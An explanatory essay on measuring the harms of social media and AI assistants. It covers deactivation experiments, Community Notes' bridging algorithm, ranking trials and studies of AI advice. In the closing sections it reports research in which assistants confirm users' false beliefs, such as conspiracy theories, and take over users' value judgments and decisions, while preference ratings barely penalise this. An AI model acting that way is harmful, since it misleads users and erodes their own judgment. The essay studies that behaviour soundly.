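Participants in these experiments are a small and unusual part of the public. The recruiting ads for the 2018 experiment reached 1.9 million people, of whom 1,661 ended up in the main comparison. In the 2020 experiment, fewer than 1% of those invited completed the study. Researchers can reweight their samples to match all users on age, education or politics, but not on willingness to quit.

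The payment also excludes anyone who would need more than $102 to leave Facebook, such as a shopkeeper who finds her customers there, so losses like hers are missing from the average. Within the 2018 sample, people who had asked for higher prices did not gain consistently more or less from leaving, which is mildly reassuring about the people excluded for asking too much.

Participants know they have given up the app, so they may feel better because they expect to, or say they do to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues asked people whether they thought the study had an agenda. Most said no or were unsure, and those who believed the researchers wanted to make Facebook look bad gave much the same results as everyone else. This makes it less likely that people were trying to please the researchers, but sincere expectations could still have lifted their mood. The one-day and one-week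 breaks in the later control groups only partly correct for these expectations, because people who sign up for a longer break may expect more from it.

An experiment lasting a few weeks may understate the harm of social media or overstate the lasting benefit of quitting. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) imagines Alice, who has used social media heavily since she was young and has come to compare herself constantly with others. Three weeks away would hardly break that habit, though three weeks of use might have been enough to start it. An experiment on quitting can therefore find little benefit even if joining did a lot of harm. The relief of quitting may also wear off. In the 2018 experiment, the effects on daily mood showed no upward trend over the four weeks, but the 35-experiment review found that longer restrictions reduced depression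 more.

### Friends who stay behind

Someone who quits an app alone still lives among people who use it. Suppose Priya would rate her university life 10 if nobody there used the app. If everyone else uses it, she would rate her life 7 if she joins in and 6 if she doesn't, because she misses jokes and invitations. She would demand payment to quit alone, which would take her from 7 to 6, but she would pay to have everyone quit, which would take her from 7 to 10. A deactivation experiment in which only she quit would find that the app was good for her.

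Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, devised a way to measure both comparisons. They asked more than 1,000 American college students for three valuations of TikTok or Instagram, each covering four weeks:

1. The payment they would need to leave while others stayed.
2. The payment they would need if the researchers were also paying other participating students at their university to leave.
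3. What they would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students leave, themselves included.

The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give the final figures for people who used each app:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
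|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving while others receive offers to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average Instagram or TikTok user wanted to be paid to leave on their own but would have paid for everyone to leave. Users with this preference most often gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying (76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok). Students who did not use the apps would have paid even more on average to be rid of them. A general dislike of technology does not explain the result, because students placed a high value on map apps when asked about everyone giving them up.

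The result is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users would have paid for a joint departure, compared with 46% of Instagram users, so by this measure most Instagram users were not trapped. The answers changed when users were asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the app: 33% of TikTok users said yes, as did 57% of Instagram users. The drop for TikTok may reflect that a month without it on campus is a smaller change than a world without it, but that does not explain why the share rose for Instagram.

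Students also had to judge a mass deactivation of Instagram that might never happen, and on average they gave it about a 45% chance. Those who thought it more likely placed a more negative value on the app, so doubt probably weakened the result. College students are also especially exposed to what their classmates do, and the trap may be weaker for people whose friends are spread over many services.

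Altman's question to Sora's users has the same two meanings. A user might say that the app had left her better off than if she alone didn't have it, but worse off than if nobody had it. The first comparison fits a user who is deciding whether to delete the app. The second is a better fit for Altman's decision, because he had promised to withdraw the service if it failed the test, which would have taken it away from everyone.

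An app can affect people who don't use it in ways besides making them miss out. Felton adds that users show its content to others, low mood can spread between friends, and schools and other institutions adapt to what most people use. Some of these effects may be good. To measure them, researchers would have to randomly assign whole schools or towns instead of individuals.

Facebook's opening to one college after another in 2004 and 2005 provides a rough substitute for a deactivation experiment. According to a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, which Allcott and colleagues cite, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 SD when Facebook arrived. That effect is about 40% larger than the gain from leaving Facebook in 2020, but it reflects joining rather than quitting, and the change affected a whole campus at once. The Facebook of 2004 and 2005 also had little in common with the 2020 version.

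### The service and its ranking

The Facebook that reached those colleges had no news feed, so any harm it did cannot have come from how a feed ranked posts. Deactivation experiments cannot show how much of an effect comes from ranking either, because people who leave lose the feed together with groups, event invitations and other features. In both the 2018 and 2020 experiments, participants could keep using Facebook Messenger, so they did not give up everything Facebook offered.

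Suppose that groups and events add 5 points to a user's rating of their month and a badly ranked feed takes away 2. An experiment that removes everything will show a loss of 3, and the operator could truthfully claim that its users are better off with the service, even though they would be better off still with a different ranking. Conversely, if an app harms people mainly by keeping them up late, the experiment may show that they are better off without it, even if its choice of videos is the best possible.

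The ChatGPT experiment is even less informative about curation. If people felt less lonely because they asked a sister for a recipe instead of the assistant, the result has little to do with which recipes the assistant would have picked. An assistant that chose better sources might have left its users lonelier, because they would have had less reason to ask anyone else.

*'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) notes that most people who want to cut down on Facebook have narrower aims than quitting, such as scrolling the news feed less while still posting in a university group. An operator could repeat a deactivation experiment under two different rankings and compare the results, but it would be looking for a small difference between two small effects. Changing the ranking while people keep the service would test the ranking more directly.

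## Ranking by approval across divided groups

Researchers need an alternative to ranking by engagement if they want to test a feed's ranking while people keep using the service. One alternative is bridging-based ranking, which compares each person's reaction with the reactions of people who usually disagree with them. It can therefore be used without waiting for anyone's later judgment.

### Popularity, neutrality and truth

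*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes the goal of bridging as more understanding and trust across divides, which leaves room for productive conflict as well as cooperation. Software cannot observe trust directly, so an operator has to rank by signs of it. Ovadya and Thorburn find "diverse approval" particularly promising, which an item earns when people who would normally disagree with its author approve of it. Simply showing people more posts from the other side is less promising because it sometimes increases hostility.

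An item can be popular without earning diverse approval. Suppose 80 of a service's 100 users lean left and 20 lean right. Only left-leaning users approve of a joke about a conservative senator, and 72 of them do. A report on a flooded town gets approval from 48 users on the left and 12 on the right. Ranking by total approvals puts the joke first, 72 to 60. A simple bridging rule scores each item by the lower of the two sides' approval rates, so the joke gets 0% and the report gets 60%.

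Bridging also does not favor the political center. People can approve of a post without agreeing with it, so an essay arguing for higher taxes can score well if people who oppose higher taxes find it fair and informative. A cautious essay will score badly if it bores both sides.

Approval from both sides also doesn't guarantee that a post is true. People on the left and right can share a false belief or a prejudice against a minority, and both may approve of a post that expresses it. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that bridging may be too neutral a goal in such cases, and that operators may need further rules about which kinds of agreement to promote.

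Bridging systems are also used outside feeds. Polis, a consultation tool that has informed digital policy in Taiwan, sorts participants into two to five groups by how they vote on each other's comments, then highlights the comments that all the groups support.

### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-documented use of bridging on a large platform is Community Notes, which lets users of X add context to posts that may mislead people. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's notes as helpful or not, and software decides which notes the public sees. Twitter began testing the system in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by the Twitter team that built it, give the model behind the scores:

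predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms have the following meanings:

- The overall mean reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- The rater intercept reflects how lenient this rater is.
- The note intercept reflects how helpful people find the note beyond what their leniency and viewpoints explain.
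- The two factors place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoint. If both fall on the same side of zero, the predicted rating rises, and if they fall on opposite sides, it drops.

The software estimates every term from the ratings alone, without being told who is on the left or the right, so people who like the same notes end up with similar factors. It chooses the values that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Because the penalty is five times as heavy on intercepts, the software attributes approval to shared viewpoints where it can. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that one-sided praise therefore gives a note a large factor and a small intercept, while praise from all sides does the opposite.

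Only the note intercept decides whether a note appears. If it is 0.40 or more, the software labels the note "helpful" and X shows it under the post. If it is −0.08 or less, the software labels the note "not helpful". Notes in between need more ratings. Notes below 0.40 stay hidden from the public, as *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) describes.

In a simplified version with one note, the overall mean and all rater intercepts are zero, raters on one side have a factor of 1 and those on the other have a factor of −1, and the squared errors are averaged over the ratings. The note has intercept *i* and factor *f*.

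Suppose only one side has rated the note, and everyone on that side called it helpful. The model predicts *i* + *f* for each of them, so the software minimizes

(1 − *i* − *f*)² + 0.15*i*² + 0.03*f*²

At the minimum, 1 − *i* − *f* equals both 0.15*i* and 0.03*f*. The factor is therefore five times the intercept, so 1 − 6*i* = 0.15*i*, which gives an intercept of 1 ÷ 6.15, or about 0.16, and a factor of about 0.81. They add up to a predicted rating of 0.98, which accounts for almost all of the praise, but most of it comes from the viewpoint factor. The note stays hidden, and a thousand more favorable ratings from the same side would not change its score.

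Now suppose equal numbers of people on each side rated the note, and all of them called it helpful. Any nonzero factor would raise the prediction for one side and lower it for the other, so the software sets the factor to zero. It then minimizes (1 − *i*)² + 0.15*i*², which gives *i* = 1 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.87, and X publishes the note.

Setting the overall mean to zero inflates these scores. If the second side had rated the first note unhelpful instead of ignoring it, the simplified model would give it 0.43, just enough for publication. In the early Birdwatch data, 58% of ratings were "helpful", and the real model's overall mean accounts for much of that general approval. With a mean of 0.5, the one-sided note scores 0.08 and the disputed note scores 0. Only the note that everyone praised is published, with a score of 0.43, just enough to qualify.

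### Whether bridging chose better notes

Before Twitter adopted this model, it used a popularity rule that required at least 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". Wojcik and colleagues compared the two methods in December 2021 in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch. Compared with people who saw a misleading tweet alone, those who also saw a note chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, and those who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely. Both Republicans and Democrats found the bridging notes more helpful than the 84% notes, Republicans by about ten percentage points and Democrats by about three.

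The researchers had used that survey to choose their algorithm, so its results may overstate how well the algorithm works. In a new survey of 15,935 people the following April, the reduction was 26%. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans, so approval from divided groups of volunteers did not lead to equal approval among the public. Lower agreement with a tweet is also an imperfect measure of whether a note is true, because a persuasive but false note could lower agreement too.

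X still uses a single viewpoint scale, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), so the system bridges only one divide. A note could win approval from both left and right while dividing religious and secular readers. In the original data, adding a second scale reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073, but those raters were all in the United States. The original penalties and thresholds are also still in use, as *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses them to reproduce the system's scores.

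### Five rankings on three platforms

Unlike a note, which adds a little to a post, a feed determines most of what a person sees on a service. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on live feeds during and after the 2024 American presidential election. They chose two of the rankings themselves, and a panel of judges helped select the other three from a contest among researchers.

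Participants installed a Chrome extension that intercepted their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds and sent the posts to the researchers' server. The server returned the posts within half a second in a new order, sometimes with posts added or removed. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so any delay affected everyone equally.

The main sample consists of 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. The experiment ran for six months, with surveys when people joined, in the week before the election, and in the week before the January 2025 inauguration.

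The main outcome was affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. The index for it combined people's 0-to-100 ratings of each party's voters with how comfortable they were having friends from each party. In the table, an asterisk marks differences from the control group that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
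|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
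| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable and politically varied news sources | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

Polarization fell slightly under all five rankings, though only two of the reductions were statistically significant on their own. The differences between the rankings are too small to show which worked best. On the 0-to-100 scale, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues estimate that the gap has grown by 0.6 points a year over four decades, so the change would reverse about two and a half years of growth.

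The evidence for even this small effect is moderate. The researchers had planned ten primary outcomes, and chance alone would produce a polarization result this strong about once in 40 tests. The effect may also depend on X. Among people who had not used X before the experiment, the reduction was only 0.015 SD and could be due to chance. Support for political violence, empathy with the other party and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

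People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. These changes are noticeable, since desktop use averaged only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X. The paper's subtitle describes less polarization "without sacrificing engagement", which may reassure an operator. But time spent is weak evidence of whether users are better off, because Omar's longer sessions could mean either that the feed is better or that it is harder to stop scrolling.

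### What participants reported later

The experience index comes closer to a later judgment. People looked back over two weeks on each platform and reported whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content that was bad for the world. Their answers became slightly less favorable overall, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts people did not follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts they might have valued. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adds that the team had not really tested the rankings on users before the experiment, and that news about the other party may be depressing.

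A worse score on this index does not necessarily mean people would have preferred their old feed. Someone who sees more reports about a war will truthfully say she has seen something that affected her badly, but she may still be glad to know about it. The survey had no question about whether people wanted to keep the new ranking.

Well-being did not change either. The estimated effect was −0.003 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.04 SD. The rankings are therefore unlikely to have produced even the 0.06 SD gain that people got from leaving Facebook for six weeks in 2020, although the two experiments used different questions.

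Only Diverse Approval ranked posts by whether both parties would approve, and it used predicted rather than actual approval. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging each post would be to an average Republican and an average Democrat. A post needed at least a 3 for both, and its score was the lower of the two. The researchers did not systematically check these ratings against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats. The weak result for Diverse Approval could mean that bridging does little, or that the model's predictions were poor.

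Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such rankings. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. It also left participants' friends with their old feeds and gave writers and politicians no reason to post differently. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) note in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* that browser extensions cannot easily change the feeds of whole groups together or draw on all the posts a platform could have shown. But a full launch might also bring new problems. Ovadya and Thorburn ask what "bridging-bait" would look like, and writers who depend on a bridging score would have a strong incentive to produce it.

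### Demoting hostile posts and hiding them

Two other trials targeted hostility directly, without looking for posts that both sides would approve of. They provide the live test that the Twitter stated-preference audit lacked.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 people shortly before the 2024 election. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility toward political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, software moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others, while control groups saw their feeds in the usual order.

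People who saw fewer hostile posts felt more than two points warmer toward the other party on the 0-to-100 scale, and people who saw more felt more than two points colder. These changes aren't directly comparable to the 1.5 points in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Piccardi and colleagues report feelings toward the other party, whereas the 1.5 points refer to the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties, which narrowed partly because people cooled toward their own.

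The ranking also affected negative emotions such as anger and sadness when researchers asked about them in the feed, but these emotions no longer differed from the control group's in the survey after the experiment. Feelings toward the other party changed in both sets of answers. A hostile post can therefore leave someone thinking worse of the other party after her anger has passed, and a survey that measures only mood would probably miss this.

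Removing hostile posts entirely may do harm. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, published by the University of Warwick in July 2026, describes a six-week trial of a browser extension for Facebook, X and Reddit. The extension hid posts and comments if software predicted that at least a third of readers would call them toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive people out of a discussion. Some of the control group saw everything, and the rest had a similar share of posts hidden at random.

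The analysis covers 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse among people who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points, and average symptoms were still elevated six weeks after the main survey. Hiding posts at random had no such effect, so gaps in the feed do not explain the result. Estimates were similar during the 2024 election campaign and in the summer of 2025.

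Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter cut people off from others. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, although the researchers added that question partway through and so had fewer answers. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people follow topics more than friends. Most of the hidden political posts with an identifiable side came from the participant's own side, and hiding a relative's rude post about the other party also hides news of that relative.

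Another possible explanation is how people compared themselves with others. Those who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds became less likely to think they had more good qualities than others, perhaps because they saw fewer people behaving badly.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives some reason to doubt that ranking toxic posts lower does as much harm as hiding them. Its toxicity-lowering ranking changed well-being by 0.003 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.05 SD. The result could differ from the Warwick trial's because toxic posts stayed in the feed for anyone who scrolled far enough. It could also differ because its questionnaire covered good spirits and energy, while the Warwick trial's covered clinical symptoms. The Warwick estimate also comes from a much smaller sample, made up of fewer than half the people who enrolled, and the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to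 0.25 SD.

People with the toxicity filter were no more likely than the control group to report that their social media experience had changed. If the filter did make them lonelier, their own judgments of their feed would probably not have revealed it.

### Approval across people and across time

Bridging compares how different people react to content at about the same time. Their agreement predicts whether a person will still endorse the content later only if the content people disagree about is also the content that person will come to regret.

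A reader's immediate approval of a post can be divided roughly into three parts:

approval now = lasting value + partisan pull + shared pull

Some content appeals to people because it shows their side winning or the other side looking foolish. Requiring approval from both sides counteracts this partisan pull, because what pleases one side annoys the other. It does not counteract shared pull, the appeal of things that grip people regardless of their politics, such as suspense, gossip or a cute animal.

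Grace, a hypothetical Democrat, sees four posts. The table gives her rating of each post out of 10, the average rating from Republicans, and her rating a month later:

| Post | Grace now | Republicans now | Bridging score (the lower of the two) | Grace a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A put-down of a Republican senator | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A feud between two singers | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| A report from her union's meeting | 7 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
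| A guide to a new tax form | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Ranking by Grace's immediate reaction would place the put-down first, and bridging would rightly rank it last. But bridging would also rank the feud first, although she later thinks no better of it than of the put-down, and the union report third, although she ends up valuing it most.

The case for bridging is strongest for posts like the put-down. When Grace enjoys one, she feels annoyed and partisan. Republican readers have no reason to share either feeling, so requiring their approval brings in some calmer judgment. The trial by Piccardi and colleagues offers some support, because the emotions that hostile posts aroused in the feed did not show up in the later survey. An operator also gets the answer immediately, instead of waiting a month for Grace to reconsider.

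But calm is only one reason to trust a later judgment. Republican readers aren't Grace, and they don't know that the union report led her to apply for a training course or that the feud kept her up until one. Partisan reactions can also last. People give years to political causes and endorse that choice on reflection, so a system that treats every one-sided approval as a passing impulse will misjudge them.

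*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examines whether agreement about notes lasts. A note can gain or lose its place because new raters arrive, even if no earlier rater has reconsidered, so changes in its score don't necessarily show that anyone changed their mind. To learn whether approval across divided groups predicts what people will approve of later, researchers would have to ask the same readers again. They could show people posts with high and low bridging scores, ask a month later which ones they were glad to have seen, and check whether the bridging score predicts those answers better than each person's first reaction does.

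### Minority interests and undivided content

Community Notes gives each note one score for everybody, although Wojcik and colleagues point out that such models are usually used to personalize recommendations. A single score makes sense for a public correction, which everyone will see, but much less for a feed. Maria's Finnish lessons would interest few people on either side of any political divide, yet a lesson might be the most valuable item she sees that week.

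The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran into this problem. In mid-November 2024, the Diverse Approval ranking stopped adding posts about city or state politics because the team wanted posts of national interest. The Challenging Stereotypes ranking excluded posts on specialized topics. Both choices are understandable when one pool of posts has to serve thousands of people, but a resident who cares about her town's school budget misses posts she would value.

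Ovadya and Thorburn note that some divides are benign, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing. Librarians' indifference to a video about trout doesn't count against the video. An operator could count only the reactions of people who fish, and look for approval from those who usually disagree with each other. It would then need enough ratings from every such group, and would have to decide which disagreements matter.

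Small groups can also lose when the subject does concern them. For example, a note might insult a minority that makes up 2% of raters and is spread evenly across both political sides. If they all reject the note and everyone else approves, the simplified Community Notes model with an overall mean of 0.5 scores it 0.48 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.42, and X publishes it. The minority would have to exceed 4% of raters to keep the note hidden.

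A safeguard against bad raters may add to the problem. Before computing the final scores, the original system dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional labels less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar rule for people who wrote poor notes, this removed about half of all raters and ratings. The rule excludes people who rate carelessly or in bad faith, but it can also exclude sincere people who often disagree with the majority.

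Much of what people watch doesn't divide them politically. If a cooking video appeals equally to both sides, its factor is zero and its intercept is just its average rating, adjusted for how lenient the raters are, so bridging measures popularity. Omar's short clips could score very well because Republicans and Democrats find them equally hard to stop watching. Ovadya and Thorburn worry that a bridging feed might fill up with cat videos for the same reason. The Diverse Approval ranking largely avoided this by replacing only posts about political and social issues, but that meant it couldn't improve the rest of the feed. Including bridging in a score for AI assistants would likewise add little to the evaluation of most requests for recipes or help with a spreadsheet.

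An operator could combine the two kinds of approval by asking people on both sides, a week after they see a post, whether they are glad they saw it, and ranking posts by the less favorable side's answers. The singers' feud would then rank low if Republicans regret seeing it as much as Grace does. The union report would still rank low, because only her side finds it useful.

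## What later outcomes show about AI assistants

An AI assistant usually answers one person in private, so people on the other side of a divide rarely get to approve or reject the answer. Researchers who want to know more than the user's first reaction have to find out what happened to that user afterwards. Following up matters most for advice about people's own lives. A user can check a spreadsheet formula within minutes but may need months to learn whether it was wise to leave a job. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, found that users sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations.

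### What users approved of at the time

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort three things:

- Beliefs: the person comes to believe something false, for example because the assistant confirms that a neighbor is spying on them.
- Value judgments: the person adopts the assistant's verdict on what is right, or on whether a partner is a good person, in place of their own.
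- Actions: the person lets the assistant make a choice that depends on their values, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

Few transcripts show what someone really values or does next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. A small model filtered out conversations where distortion was barely relevant, such as purely technical requests. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. For actions, a user asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, and a user handing over many decisions in several areas of life counts as severe. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because software that rated everything "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases.

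The table combines rates from the paper with some from Anthropic's summary of it. The last column covers conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened.

| What the conversation might distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
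| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Although severe cases are rare, Sharma and colleagues estimate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

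Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation.

This does not mean that people like losing control of their decisions. A woman who asks for a ready-to-send apology to her sister and receives one got what she wanted, and the apology may work. Sharma and colleagues accept that relying on someone else's judgment is often sensible, as when a patient relies on a doctor. But a developer that looked only at these ratings would miss the cases that go wrong.

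Approval fell below average when the transcript contained signs that people had acted against their own values or adopted the assistant's value judgments. Anthropic's summary describes this as users rating conversations poorly once they appear to have acted on them. The method partly explains the result, because the software often identified these cases by looking for expressions of regret. Someone who sent a message Claude had drafted and was glad they did would not have been in the group. The drop shows that people who voice regret also give poor ratings, but it doesn't show how often people who act on the advice come to disapprove of it.

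By contrast, people who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-ups than average. In one cluster of about 50 conversations, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and similar stories. Some ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of them, yet most went on believing. In another cluster of about the same size, users sent AI-drafted messages to relatives, former partners or people they hoped to date, and many regretted it immediately. One typical comment was "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who send a message that backfires soon get an angry reply or silence, but people who believe in secret surveillance may never get such feedback, and they have no reason to regret a belief they still hold.

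Ratings also matter because developers use human feedback to train assistants. Many train a preference model to predict which of several answers people would prefer, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial conversations designed to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgment. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each and selected the one the preference model scored highest. The share of selected answers that took over the user's judgment changed little. The preference model therefore did little to reduce such answers, though it favored them less strongly than the thumbs-up data might suggest.

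### Regret that never reaches the transcript

Daniel, a hypothetical user, asks an AI assistant to draft a letter to his brother about their late mother's house. He likes the draft, gives it a thumbs-up and sends it. His brother stops answering his calls. Three weeks later, Daniel tells a friend he wishes he had written the letter himself, but the only feedback in the transcript is his thumbs-up.

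Suppose 1,000 people send such letters and 200 come to regret it, but only ten tell the assistant in the same conversation. Someone who read the transcripts perfectly would find regret in 1% of cases instead of 20%. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they would also have missed a user who complained in a new chat the next day. For these reasons, they think their rates of actual distortion are probably lower bounds.

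Errors by the software could instead make the rates too high. It found signs of distorted actions in 1 in 5,600 conversations. If it wrongly flagged just 1 in 10,000, more than half of those cases would be mistakes, so the transcripts are better evidence that such regret exists than of how common it is.

They are also more likely to capture regret that comes quickly. A user may learn within minutes that a text message has offended someone, while the conversation is still open. It may take a year to learn that a career plan was a bad idea, and by then few people would think to tell the assistant that wrote it.

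### Following advice for two or three weeks

Researchers running a trial can follow people after the conversation ends and ask everyone the same questions. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Each person talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then widely used in ChatGPT. Most discussed a health, career or relationship issue, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies and interests. About 95% answered further questions two to three weeks later.

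By then, 75.6% of the people who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions about hobbies. People were no less likely to follow advice when it was harder to reverse or had larger consequences. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

The follow-up survey included a question close to retrospective endorsement: "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" The two groups' answers did not differ. People who had followed advice rated its effect about one point higher out of five than those who had not, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may be more ready to change, or more inclined to report that a change helped.

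Well-being showed no lasting gain over the control group. On a combined score from ten questionnaires, people who had discussed a personal problem were 0.09 points worse off than the control group right after the conversation, perhaps because the problem was fresh in their minds. At the follow-up the gap was 0.02 points, which chance could easily explain. Averages might hide serious harm to a few people, so the researchers also counted how many developed clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. About 6% to 8% did in every group.

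The paper's full title states that AI advice does not improve well-being, but the trial compared that advice with another conversation with the same chatbot. If both conversations helped or harmed people equally, the trial would have found no difference. It also did not compare the chatbot with talking to a friend or doctor, or with spending an evening thinking about the problem alone. Three weeks may also be too short for the benefits of advice on a job application to appear. The trial does show that a single conversation can influence what many people do, if their own reports are accurate. It also shows that taking advice is not evidence of having benefited from it.

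The study also tested a safer product than many people use, because software checked every reply and replaced harmful advice before participants saw it. Without that filter, about 1% of participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

### Asking about regret after five days

Luettgau and colleagues gave some versions of the chatbot personal details about the participant, which raised the share of participants who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People who confide in an assistant that has personal details about them might later wish they had revealed less or relied on it less.

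In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind analyzed responses from 992 people who had discussed relationships with an AI model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Some participants used a model that remembered earlier sessions, others used one with a profile based on a long survey they had filled in, and a control group used a model with neither. After the last session, the researchers asked participants whether they regretted sharing information or regretted their decisions during the study.

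Regret was 0.08 SD higher with memory and 0.13 SD higher with the survey profile than in the control group, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers had planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD, so it could have missed smaller ones. The true effect of the survey profile could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.3 SD, and Akbulut and colleagues still say such profiles may increase regret about sharing information.

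The study asked about regret very soon after the conversations. A woman who had described her marriage to the model that afternoon had hardly had time to try its suggestions, let alone find out whether they worked. All three groups had used an assistant, so the comparison could show only whether personalization adds to regret, not how many people regret confiding in an assistant at all.

People may have been unaware of disclosures they might regret. The researchers counted personal disclosures in the messages and found that the number rose faster over the five days among people whose model had a memory, but those people did not report disclosing more than anyone else. Asking whether they regretted sharing so much would be more informative if they first saw a list of what they had shared.

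The week also seems to have affected how people felt about other advisers. Participants in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but the survey-profile group showed no such drop for friends or experts. Because everyone used an AI model, the trial cannot show how much of the drop came from AI and how much from five days of questions about relationships.

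### Four weeks of daily conversation

Repeated use can change how much people enjoy an assistant and how attached they are to it, and the two do not always change together. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one language model by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal calculations. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm, joked, claimed feelings and took a friendly interest in the person. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version, and either personal and emotional topics or British politics to discuss.

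In the first session, people rated the warmer, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. A developer that compared them in a single session would have measured almost three times the advantage that remained after a month. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the versions at any stage.

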